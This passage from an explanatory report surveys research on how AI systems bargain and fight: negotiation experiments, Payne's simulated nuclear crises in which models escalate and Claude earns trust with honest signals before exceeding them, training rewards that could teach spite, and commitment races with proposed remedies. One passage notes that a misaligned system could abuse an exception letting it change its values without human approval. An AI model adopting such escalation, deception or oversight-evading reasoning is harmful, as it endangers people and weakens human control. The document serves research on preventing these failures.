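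All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, and only three of the contracts lost money for one side. Depending on the pair of companies, the contracts achieved 95 to 99 percent of the largest possible profit, before any deduction for delay. When the same three models negotiated with copies of themselves, they averaged 98.9 percent. Most of the losses came when Qwen was the seller. Negotiating with a different model did not prevent agreement, but it changed who gained. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus. For sellers facing a copy, this is the share left after the buyer's.

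| Model | Buyer facing a copy | Buyer facing rivals' models | Seller facing a copy | Seller facing rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

Gemini's deals with a copy of itself looked even because both sides opened with aggressive offers that cancelled out. Against the other models, it got the most as both buyer and seller. Opus's advantage over Haiku may therefore not carry over to other companies' models. Within a family, the more capable model tended to get more, as GPT-5.2 did against the smaller GPT-5-mini, but Qwen3-Max was a weak seller despite being its company's best model in the experiment.

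The models also all tended towards equal shares, which may have made agreement easier. When delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, game theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13 percent of the surplus, but buyers in these mixed pairs got 46 percent. Liang and Xu found the same tendency in all nine models that they tested against copies of themselves. It may have made the models better partners for unfamiliar agents than the small agents, which had learned different norms.

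*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) also found that language models cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by reinforcement learning usually do. In the card game Hanabi, teams that combined a model from xAI with one from OpenAI had scores between those each model achieved with copies of itself. However, all players in Hanabi share one score, so they have no conflicting interests.

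Liang and Xu's negotiators had conflicting interests but little to disagree about. Their instructions gave both sides the same profit formulas and costs of delay, and left only the level of demand secret. Failing to reach a deal was worth exactly zero to both, so neither could overestimate what it would get without one, as two overconfident systems facing a fight could.

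## Simulated nuclear crises, and how training could teach aggression

The agents in Anthropic's markets and in Liang and Xu's negotiations had no way to attack each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that could attack each other. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released stronger models.

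### Thirty options, from surrender to nuclear war

One state, Alpha, had more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347) and better technology, while the other, Beta, had the larger army. The models' briefings described Alpha's leader as cautious and Beta's as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Seven scenarios supplied reasons for the crisis, such as a race for rare minerals or signs that the other side was about to launch a surprise attack.

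Every turn, the two sides chose an action at the same moment from a list of 30. Payne adapted the list from the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a strategist who in 1965 described conflict as a climb through steps of growing intensity. Each step had a number, but the models saw only the descriptions:

| Hidden value | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 ways of giving ground | Complete surrender (−95), a symbolic concession (−5) |
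| 0 | 1 neutral option | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 kinds of pressure without nuclear weapons | Limited sanctions (20), full-scale assault (80) |
| 125 to 350 | 4 nuclear warnings and threats | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125), threatening the rival's forces (350) |
| 450 to 725 | 3 kinds of limited nuclear attack | One strike on a military target (450), several strikes (725) |
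| 850 and 950 | 2 threats of all-out attack | Threatening major cities (850) |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack on the capital and population centres |

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation in writing and forecast the rival's next action. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The rival saw both after the turn, and its later briefings showed whether the last five signals had matched the actions taken. A nuclear action that went far beyond its signal stayed in the briefings longer, with a weight that shrank by about 15 percent a turn. A model could therefore earn trust with honest signals and then use it for one surprise.

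The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider. A 5-point lead won the game outright. When Claude played itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later, the trailing copy threatened its opponent's cities (850) while its opponent threatened only military forces (350), and the trailing copy won.

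Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side chose an action of 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only that side learned that the increase was unintended.

### What happened in 95 percent of the games

Accounts disagree about what the most quoted figure, 95 percent, measures. King's College London's press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline, but quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports such use in 20 of the 21 games. Payne's paper contains both figures. At least one side made a nuclear warning or threat in every game, both sides did so in 95 percent of games, and 95 percent of games also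 reached the level that the paper calls tactical use. The only game that did not reach that level was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side did more over 40 turns than announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

The figure for nuclear use may be too high. The paper counts every action of 450 or above, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side could be counted without firing anything. Accidents also add to the count, since one step up from a threat against the rival's forces (350) is a nuclear strike (450). A long game also counts even if it includes only one strike. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose options of 450 or above in at most 11 percent of its actions.

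The models differed in how far they went. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a level, and its record against the other two models:

| Model | Tactical use (450+) | Threat of all-out attack (850+) | Strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
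| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on turn 4 of a game whose scenario warned of an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in another. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make actions more violent and that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 never had a chance to respond.

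### Nobody gave ground

No model chose any of the eight ways of giving ground. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to its original positions, which made up about 7 percent of all actions. When models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without conceding anything. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

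Rivals seldom backed down after a threat. After an action of 125 or above, the other side chose a milder action 25 percent of the time, and after one of 450 or above, 18 percent. In a different count in the paper's appendix, the second figure is 14 percent (4 of 28 cases). Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25 percent as the rate after tactical use, but the paper's own figures for that are lower. All these rates need to be compared with how often the models chose a milder action when nobody had made a threat. If that was also a quarter of the time, the threats made no difference.

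Copies of the same model did not reliably avoid escalation either. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Payne thinks each copy took the other's threats seriously and responded by escalating faster, so believable threats sped up the conflict instead of deterring it. But each model played itself only once, and the three games used different scenarios.

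### Forecasting the rival

The forecasts let Payne compare what each model believed about its rival with what the rival did:

| Model | Average error of forecasts | Direction of error | Forecasts within 50 points | Own actions within 50 points of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Expected 6 points too much escalation | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Expected 43 points too little | 59% | 75% |
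| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Expected 55 points too much | 51% | 50% |

A 50-point margin is wide near the bottom of the ladder, where it is the difference between limited sanctions (20) and a ground advance with sustained bombardment (70). The errors were also concentrated where they did the most harm. When the models underestimated a rival, they missed by 135 to 179 points on average.

GPT-5.2's forecasts fit the definition of a miscalibrated belief about a rival's resolve. It kept expecting restraint from Claude. Claude encouraged this by matching its own signals in 84 percent of its milder actions, but it exceeded them in 70 percent of its actions between 200 and 500. GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at predicting its own behaviour. It seems not to have considered that the mismatches were deliberate, although its briefing listed them.

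Gemini made a different mistake, similar to the failures to act on correct beliefs in other experiments. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast another threat, and lost.

The 46 accidents across 18 games created private information, but no model ever told its rival that an action had been unintended, even though the instructions invited it to consider doing so. Rivals took the accidents for aggression, which Payne compares to people's habit of blaming others' behavior on character instead of circumstances. But a well-calibrated rival would often have drawn the same conclusion, because accidents affected at most 15 percent of nuclear-level actions, while Claude went beyond its signals in most of its actions above 200. A claim that an action was accidental would also have been hard to believe, since any attacker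 could make it.

### Why deadlines changed GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median highest action rose from 175 in the games without deadlines to 900 in the games with them. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, Claude was about one point from outright victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out attack and won.

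Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers. If raters like diplomatic language, a model may come to value avoiding escalation for its own sake. On this view, training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate. Certain defeat could overcome that reluctance, but the training still influenced how the model escalated. Even its most extreme plans avoided population centres, and it never chose the highest level of escalation. Payne cannot test this hypothesis without OpenAI's training records, and he acknowledges that the model's restraint may have another source.

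The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for the behaviour near deadlines. In the race for minerals, the side with more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It would certainly have lost by holding back, and its rival had no later turn in which to retaliate. Suppose that a last-turn strike loses A 10 units and gives it a probability p of winning 100, while holding back leaves it with nothing. The strike is worth 100p − 10 on average, so an ideal player would strike whenever p is above 10 percent. As a way to win, GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games was stranger than its last-turn strike, because it kept losing those games.

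The scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. In the one about a surprise attack, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their country's independence and that they had to consider every option. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result is still a warning for developers, because tests without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look far milder than it was under pressure.

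### No settlement to find

In Payne's game, unlike the dispute between A and B over 100 units, the two states had nothing to save by agreeing. One state gained territory only when the other lost it. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but those losses did not count towards victory. The list of actions included no treaty and no way to divide the territory and stop. The game therefore had no bargaining surplus or bargaining range, so its results cannot show whether the models would have missed a settlement.

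The rules also made concessions unattractive. A side that gave ground widened the gap between the two sides' actions, so it lost territory and got nothing in return, and several scenarios included warnings that allies would desert a side that backed down. A threat against cities counted for no more than a threat against military forces until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A side that wanted its strongest threats to win territory therefore needed someone to use a nuclear weapon first. The LessWrong post makes the general point that aggression went together with winning.

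The models were also playing roles in a story. People who play strategy games launch missiles that they would never launch in real life, and a model playing a leader with a taste for dramatic gestures may do what the story seems to call for. Payne argues that the roles did not determine the results, because every model played both states and kept its own style. The briefings may still have made all of them more violent. In Anthropic's markets, telling agents to bargain hard had little measurable effect, but those agents were running ordinary errands and faced no existential threat.

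The models also did not learn from winning or losing, since no training took place during the games. The results reflect habits the models already had and how those habits interacted with the rules.

### Critics and other simulations

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error, because wargames are meant to study human judgement and these games provide data only about language models. The objection matters less when the question is how AI systems would treat each other, because then the behaviour of language models is what needs studying.

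Their explanation of the results is more relevant. Classic texts on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, but few describe how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think. Human text could plausibly teach models aggression in this way, though nobody has tested this by changing the training text. Panda and Reddie also say Payne suggests that training with human feedback causes escalation, but he hypothesises that it caused GPT-5.2's restraint.

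Payne thinks the models may lack the fear that made leaders cautious in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He told Axios the models were "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold. He also considers another explanation, that the human taboo on nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. No crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use since 1945, but 80 years is a short record, and some of those crises may have ended peacefully by luck.

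Other simulations have given mixed results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2024 experiment, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all showed some escalation, but peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models found similar risks, and better reasoning did not reduce them. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is better evidence that models differ from people than Payne's games, which had no human players.

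Leo Keay reaches a milder conclusion in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose a conventional war, but their use was usually limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how far his results differ from Payne's.

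A simulation described in the magazine War on the Rocks was even more peaceful. Two nuclear states with an old border dispute avoided war over several turns, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after one of them received new tactical weapons, this time without demonstrations. In both tests the players set their own goals, whereas Payne's scenarios specified the consequences of defeat. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) raises another doubt about how general his results are, because all his games were in English and other languages may carry different attitudes to nuclear weapons. These experiments suggest that the framing and rules of a crisis affect how violent a model becomes at least as much as any fixed aggressiveness does.

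### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

In Payne's open-ended games, Claude escalated readily and won all six it played against other models, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four. A win depends only on being ahead of the rival, so if a developer trained GPT-5.2 on these games and rewarded each win, the reward would push it to escalate, even though its restraint kept the wars smaller.

The same effect appears in a simpler case. An agent can make a deal that pays 5 to each side, or start a fight that pays −1 to itself and −4 to its rival. An agent that cares only about its own payoff takes the deal. Now suppose that training rewards the agent with its own payoff minus k times its rival's, where k measures how much the reward penalises the rival's success. The two options are then worth:

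- deal: 5 − 5k
- fight: −1 − k(−4) = −1 + 4k

The fight scores higher than the deal when −1 + 4k > 5 − 5k, or k > 2/3. If k is 1, so that only the agent's lead over its rival matters, the deal scores 0 and the fight scores 3. The agent would then give up 6 units of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by 9.

Such a reward can also eliminate the bargaining range. At k = 0.8, the fight scores 2.2 and the equal split scores 1. The agent would still accept a deal that gave it at least about 5.7 of the 10 units, and a rival with the same reward would rather accept the rest than be attacked. But if the rival could start a fight on the same terms, it would also need about 5.7 units, and no division of 10 could satisfy both. The earlier example of a surprise attack had the same problem, but here the reward creates it.

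Scoring agents only by wins and losses has the same effect as writing k into a formula, and so does keeping whichever of two agents finishes ahead. Training can also compare scores without this danger. Bergemann and colleagues compared each attempt only with others by the same model, so hurting the opponent brought no reward unless it also raised the model's own share.

### Spite in a small population

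Evolution can favour harm for the same reason. A trait spreads if the animals that have it leave more offspring than the rest of the population, so an animal can gain an advantage by harming others even if it loses something itself. Clifton cites work on how selection can favour such spite, from Hamilton (1970) to Forber and Smead (2016), as a parallel to the training pressures he warns of.

The size of the population matters. Suppose that N agents compete, and selection favours those that do best compared with the average of the others. An agent pays a cost c to inflict a harm h on one rival. Its own score falls by c, and the average of the other N − 1 agents falls by h/(N − 1). It gains ground if

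h/(N − 1) > c.

In the example, the agent loses 6 units and the rival loses 9 by fighting instead of taking the deal. With two agents, the agent gains ground because the rival loses more. With three, the average of the others falls by only 4.5, so the agent loses ground by fighting. Harming a rival can still help the agent in larger groups if the agent loses less by doing it. If it could take 9 units from a rival while losing only 1 itself, it would gain ground in any population of up to nine agents.

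This suggests that training in pairs is riskier than training in a large league. But a league can still reward spite near the top of the standings. If only first place counts and only one rival can still take it, that rival's loss helps the leader as much as an equal gain of its own.

Spite can also benefit an agent whose reward doesn't depend on comparing scores, because it can win better terms, as it did for A in the dispute over 100 units. If the agent's training partners learn to expect refusals and offer more, rewarding the agent for its own payoff could reinforce the spite. Partners that never change their behaviour would not create this incentive, because refusing a profitable offer from them only lowers the agent's payoff.

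Selection may favour aggression only towards outsiders. Clifton cites a 2007 paper by Choi and Bowles on how altruism within a group and hostility towards other groups can evolve together. Suppose that three agents each give up 1 unit to attack another team, take 6 units from it and share them equally. Each attacker gains 1 unit overall, and the victims lose 6. Training that rewards the team would reinforce both the attack and the sharing. Agents trained this way could trade generously with their own copies and still be dangerous to systems from another developer.

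### Whether the habit would carry over

None of the experiments that trained language models to haggle rewarded a model for harming its opponent beyond the value of its own deal. They therefore do not show whether a relative reward would teach models aggression that carries over to other settings.

Haggling might also hide the aggression that such a reward taught. If a model acting as the seller gets a share s of the surplus, a relative reward is worth s − k(1 − s), and walking away is worth zero. The model should therefore refuse any share below k/(1 + k), which is 40 percent when k is 2/3 and half when k is 1. A developer who saw it turn down poor offers might take it for a firm bargainer. The aggression would show only when the model could harm the buyer more than it would by walking away.

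Indirect evidence suggests that strategic habits carry over between settings. Payne compares his results with a 2025 experiment in which he and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 decisions by earlier models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs, and Anthropic's adapted. Payne sees similar styles in the nuclear games. The resemblance is loose, and it is limited evidence of carry-over because both experiments were contests between two rivals and the models were of different generations. If Payne's account of GPT-5.2 is correct, it would be a more striking case, because a preference that people rewarded in ordinary conversations would have affected how a model fought a simulated war.

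A direct test could train two copies of one model to haggle, one with k = 0 and the other with k = 1. Each copy would then divide land and energy with a new partner, with no reward at stake and the option to damage the partner in a way that also left itself worse off. If only the copy trained on relative reward used that option, its aggression would have carried over from training. The researchers could then point out how the damage had left it worse off. If it stopped, it had probably misjudged its own interests, but if it continued, it might have acquired a preference for harm, which it would have no reason to give up on reflection.

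Clifton proposes finding and removing training environments that reward spite, provided that this does not make the agents less competitive. That condition is hard to meet when the task is a contest, such as competing for a contract that only one company can win. Developers could at least record each side's payoff as well as the score. In the example with k = 1, the agent's score rises from 0 to 3 when it learns to fight, while its own payoff falls from 5 to −1.

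## Demands locked in too early, and whether later systems could repair them

Two AI systems could end up in a destructive conflict even if neither was spiteful and both reasoned well. This can happen if each commits to a demand before it knows the other's, and the two demands add up to more than there is to divide.

### Asking for 50 or for 60

Suppose A and B each lock in a demand for part of 100 units without seeing the other's demand. Each side gets what it demanded if the demands total 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. A is sure that B will demand either 40 or 50, so A can safely demand 50. A could instead demand 60, which succeeds only if B demands 40. If A gives that a probability of p, demanding 60 is worth 60p on average, which is more than 50 when p is above 5/6.

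Suppose A puts p at 90 percent, because nine of the last ten systems it dealt with asked for 40. It demands 60, expecting to get 54 on average. If B has had the same experience, it also demands 60, and both get nothing. Each made the best choice given its evidence-based beliefs, but neither considered that the other might reason the same way.

Well-calibrated beliefs make this failure rarer but don't rule it out. Suppose pairs of systems drawn from a large population must split 100. Two thirds of the systems demand 40, one third demand 60, and all of them know these proportions. A demand of 40 always succeeds. A demand of 60 succeeds two thirds of the time, so it also yields 40 on average, while a demand of 50 yields only 33. No system can gain by changing its demand, yet in one pair out of nine, both systems lock in 60 and get nothing.

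If every system in this population believed that 90 percent of the others would ask for 40, all of them would demand 60 and no pair would reach a deal. One overconfident system can be enough to prevent a deal, because a demand of 60 is also incompatible with a demand of 50. Wrongly expecting a tough rival does less harm, because a system that asks for 40 or 50 still gets a deal, though it may leave some units unclaimed. GPT-5.2 was overconfident in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, where it kept expecting more restraint from Claude than Claude showed.

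### Why better means of commitment do not remove the problem

AI systems may become much better than people at making binding commitments. DiGiovanni describes how this could go wrong in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. In his example, two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

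The delay is dangerous because each side gains by committing first. If B learns in time that A can no longer accept less than 60, B does best to ask for 40. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry, which makes it more likely that both commit before either can check the other's demand. A person who saw that the demands clashed might back down, but a successor locked into its demand could not.

A conditional commitment could let two systems recover from incompatible demands. A could demand 60 but accept 40 if it verifies that B has locked in a demand that conflicts with its own. Two systems with this rule would discover the clash and still get at least 40 each. But if B can read A's rule, B does best to lock in 60 unconditionally, which leaves A with 40. A may foresee this and lock in 60 unconditionally too. That is worth 60p to A, where p is now the chance that B gives way, so A prefers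 it to a certain 40 when p is above 2/3. If both systems reason like this, neither adopts the rule that would have guaranteed each of them at least 40. Norm-switching policies had the same disadvantage against rigid partners.

### A model without equilibrium

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) divides bargaining between two AI systems into two phases, before and after the time T at which each system knows which program the other has committed to. A program is a rule for bargaining that can respond to the other side's rule. After T, the systems tell each other their demands and what they would do if the talks failed. They then either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and do what they said they would.

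One of his examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the other side disagrees. Two copies of this program would divide the resource equally, because neither ever accepts less than half, so neither can prove that the other would give in. The program would take everything from a rival that always gives in, and it would fight a rival that had locked in a demand for 60 percent.

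Most of the danger arises before T, when neither system knows what the other will do. At any moment, a system can restrict which programs it will later use, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It may restrict itself only partly, for example by handing later decisions to a successor that reasons in a particular way.

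An agent can have good reason to cut itself off from news of the other side's commitments. Suppose A plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. B might lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping that A will give way on hearing of it. If B can see that A has cut itself off from such news, B has less reason to make an early demand, because it can't influence A. But B may cut itself off for the same reason, and both could then commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

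DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments before T, or that they reach an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each side must in effect have guessed the other's strategy correctly. A theory that assumes equilibrium therefore leaves out the case where two systems are each confident the other will take 40, and both are wrong. Assuming equilibrium is more reasonable for systems that bargain with each other often and learn from the results.

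He assumes that commitments are fully credible, neither side has private information and only two systems are involved. He doubts that dropping the first two assumptions would change which remedies look most promising. The model contains no probabilities, so it shows how the failure could happen but not how often.

### Keeping the demands and changing the fight

One kind of remedy leaves the demands unchanged but makes a clash less destructive. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed it in 2022 as a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In the usual approach, as DiGiovanni summarizes it, the agents make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were just as harmful as before.

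In simulated conflict, two systems bargain exactly as they would have done, but commit to accept the result of a simulated war if the bargaining fails. The earlier proposal for simulated war was a way to settle a dispute about the odds. Here it takes effect only once demands have clashed. In A and B's original dispute, where a real fight costs each side 10 units and each has an even chance of winning, the average results are:

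| Demands of A and B | With a real fight | With a simulated fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 |

Even the loser is better off, getting 0 instead of minus 10. The systems don't have to agree on what would be fair, and neither has to lower its demand. For this to work, the loser still has to keep its word, and the simulation has to resemble the war it replaces.

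The replacement can still be a conflict. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, A and B negotiate over the values of a jointly built successor. A insists on half, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can keep its original demand but add a clause that applies only if the other has one too. In the clause, each proposes that if its demand is refused, both sides try to seize power without any doomsday device. If the proposals match, the systems still fight, but B doesn't trigger the device.

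A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from its real one. Suppose B threatens to wreck some of A's computers unless A hands over 10 units. A gives in 60 percent of the time, and B carries out the threat the rest of the time, in which case B loses 10 units and A loses 30. On average, B gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units by making the threat, and A loses 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

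A now builds a successor that calculates digits of pi but also cares, for its own sake, whether anyone knocks down a certain statue. B would lose 9 units by knocking it down, and the successor gives in to threats against the statue just as often as A gave in to threats against the computers. B now does better to threaten the statue, which gives it an expected 6 − 0.4 × 9 = 2.4 units. B demands the same amount as before and gets it equally often, but a toppled statue doesn't matter to A's original goal, so A's expected loss by that goal falls from 18 units to 6. The successor doesn't need to have the new preference, as long as B can verify that it will respond to such threats as if it did.

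### When each side would want to take part

Neither side may be willing to adopt a change alone, even if both would benefit from adopting it together. DiGiovanni identifies three worries. A rival that also adopts the change might bargain more aggressively because failure has become less harmful, a rival that refuses might do the same, and the two sides might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original problem.

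In the 50-or-60 example, A has more reason to demand 60 when it expects to do better in a clash. When a clash left A with nothing, A needed to be more than 83 percent sure that B would ask for 40 before it risked demanding 60. If a clash leads to a real fight worth 40 units to A, then a demand of 60 is worth 60p + 40(1 − p), and A needs to be only more than 50 percent sure. If it leads to a simulated fight worth 50, A should demand 60 whenever there is any chance that B will ask for 40. That does little damage if B also accepts the simulated result. If B does not, A has locked in a demand that it would never have made against such a rival, and the two fight a real war.

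DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to prevent this:

- Participation independence means that an agent's demands are the same as if the other side had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence means that they are the same as if the agent had known, before setting its demands, that the other side would not take part.

A system meets only the first condition if it demands 60 from everyone but would have demanded 50 had it known that its rival would refuse a simulated fight. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary, and DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear. The second condition is appealing in practice because, when it holds, adding the remedy cannot make things worse with rivals who reject it.

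In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would individually prefer to adopt a particular safe Pareto improvement. This improvement guarantees each agent at least what it would have got by surrendering completely. To achieve this, each side offers the other a fallback that is no better for the recipient than complete surrender, so neither side gains by holding out to reach the fallback.

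The guarantee does not help A and B with these payoffs, because A would get nothing by surrendering completely and 40 units on average by fighting. The result would apply only if fighting cost each side more than 50 units, which would make war worse than surrender for both. It protects against catastrophes such as mutual destruction, but two systems could satisfy it and still waste a large share of what they were fighting over.

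The proof also depends on assumptions that DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better. One is that the agents choose their commitments independently, whereas real systems might announce theirs early to influence the other side. Unpublished work suggests that the core argument holds without this assumption, but he still needs to check that result.

Another assumption is that A does not expect B to punish it for offering a fallback. The argument is that A can withhold the fallback from any rival that bargains harder because of the offer, so B would lose by bargaining harder. But B might base its demands only on crude information, such as whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from everyone who does. DiGiovanni also concedes that one of the 2024 algorithms is open to exploitation because it offers a fallback unconditionally. Making the offer conditional seems an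 easy fix, though he has not confirmed this formally.

Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made, which is a much stronger requirement than reading a rival's promise. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, because B would only need to check that A had changed its successor's goals and handed over control completely.

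Surrogate goals have their own timing problem, because a system that sets its demands first, knowing that its successor's surrogate goal will absorb the threats, has nothing at stake and can make reckless demands. If it adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands, it still has something to lose when a rival carries out a threat, so it has a reason to be moderate. Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if A does better with a surrogate goal than with its original strategy, it might do better still with a third strategy, such as creating a successor that never gives in to threats.

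### How early choices could rule the remedies out

DiGiovanni expects AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. The argument that capable systems would remove their own flaws works only if the remedies are still available when the systems become wise enough to want them, but an early commitment may have ruled them out.

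Whether a later system can repair an early commitment depends on what the commitment covers. A successor that can never accept less than 60 units can still agree to a simulated fight, because that doesn't change its demand. It cannot agree if it must also answer every refusal with a real attack. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that developers might build software that separates an agent's demands from its rules for renegotiating, so that locking in the demands would not lock in the rules.

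People could also rule out a remedy by accident. In one of the agenda's examples, developers worried about misalignment forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it can't consult humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. But the system would then judge for itself whether humans can be consulted, and a misaligned system could abuse that.

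The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models for such mistakes, including recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, misjudging whether a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement, and being too sure about questions that experts dispute. It wants to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents and simulated diplomacy. The agenda reports no failure rates, and its evidence on current models is anecdotal. DiGiovanni writes that they have mostly reasoned poorly about these concepts, even when researchers gave them substantial background material, though they help with some tasks. He also thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.

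### Attitudes that training can shift

Whether a system would choose to use these remedies may depend on which decision theory it follows. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of good results, which can include evidence about what others who reason alike will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a system that follows causal decision theory attacks, because its choice cannot affect the copy's. A system that follows evidential decision theory usually keeps the peace, because the copy will probably do the same.

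DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that such attitudes are not self-correcting. He infers that the attitudes of early systems and of people might shape those of later systems even if nobody locks them in. If he is right, a later system might not correct an attitude it inherited, however well it reasoned.

An experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how such an attitude could arise. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on 32 scenarios in which it faced a copy of itself, such as two market stalls deciding whether to cut their prices. In the basic version, each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

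The researchers collected 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the others in the group, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 90 percent of a large group cooperated, a cooperating attempt would earn 0.8 points on average and a defecting one 1.8. Training therefore favoured defection, although a group earns nothing if everyone defects.

After the training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when the researchers asked which theory was correct. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two switched the other way. The training included no abstract questions about decision theory, so the change carried over from the model's choices to its stated opinions.

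The researchers stress that they made the setting very simple so that any effect would be easy to detect, and that companies are unlikely to train models on such obvious dilemmas. So far, stronger models have shown less support for causal decision theory. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each for their favourite theory, both always chose functional decision theory, which also usually favours cooperating with a copy. One commenter objected that such answers may reflect a model's prediction of what the person asking wants to hear.

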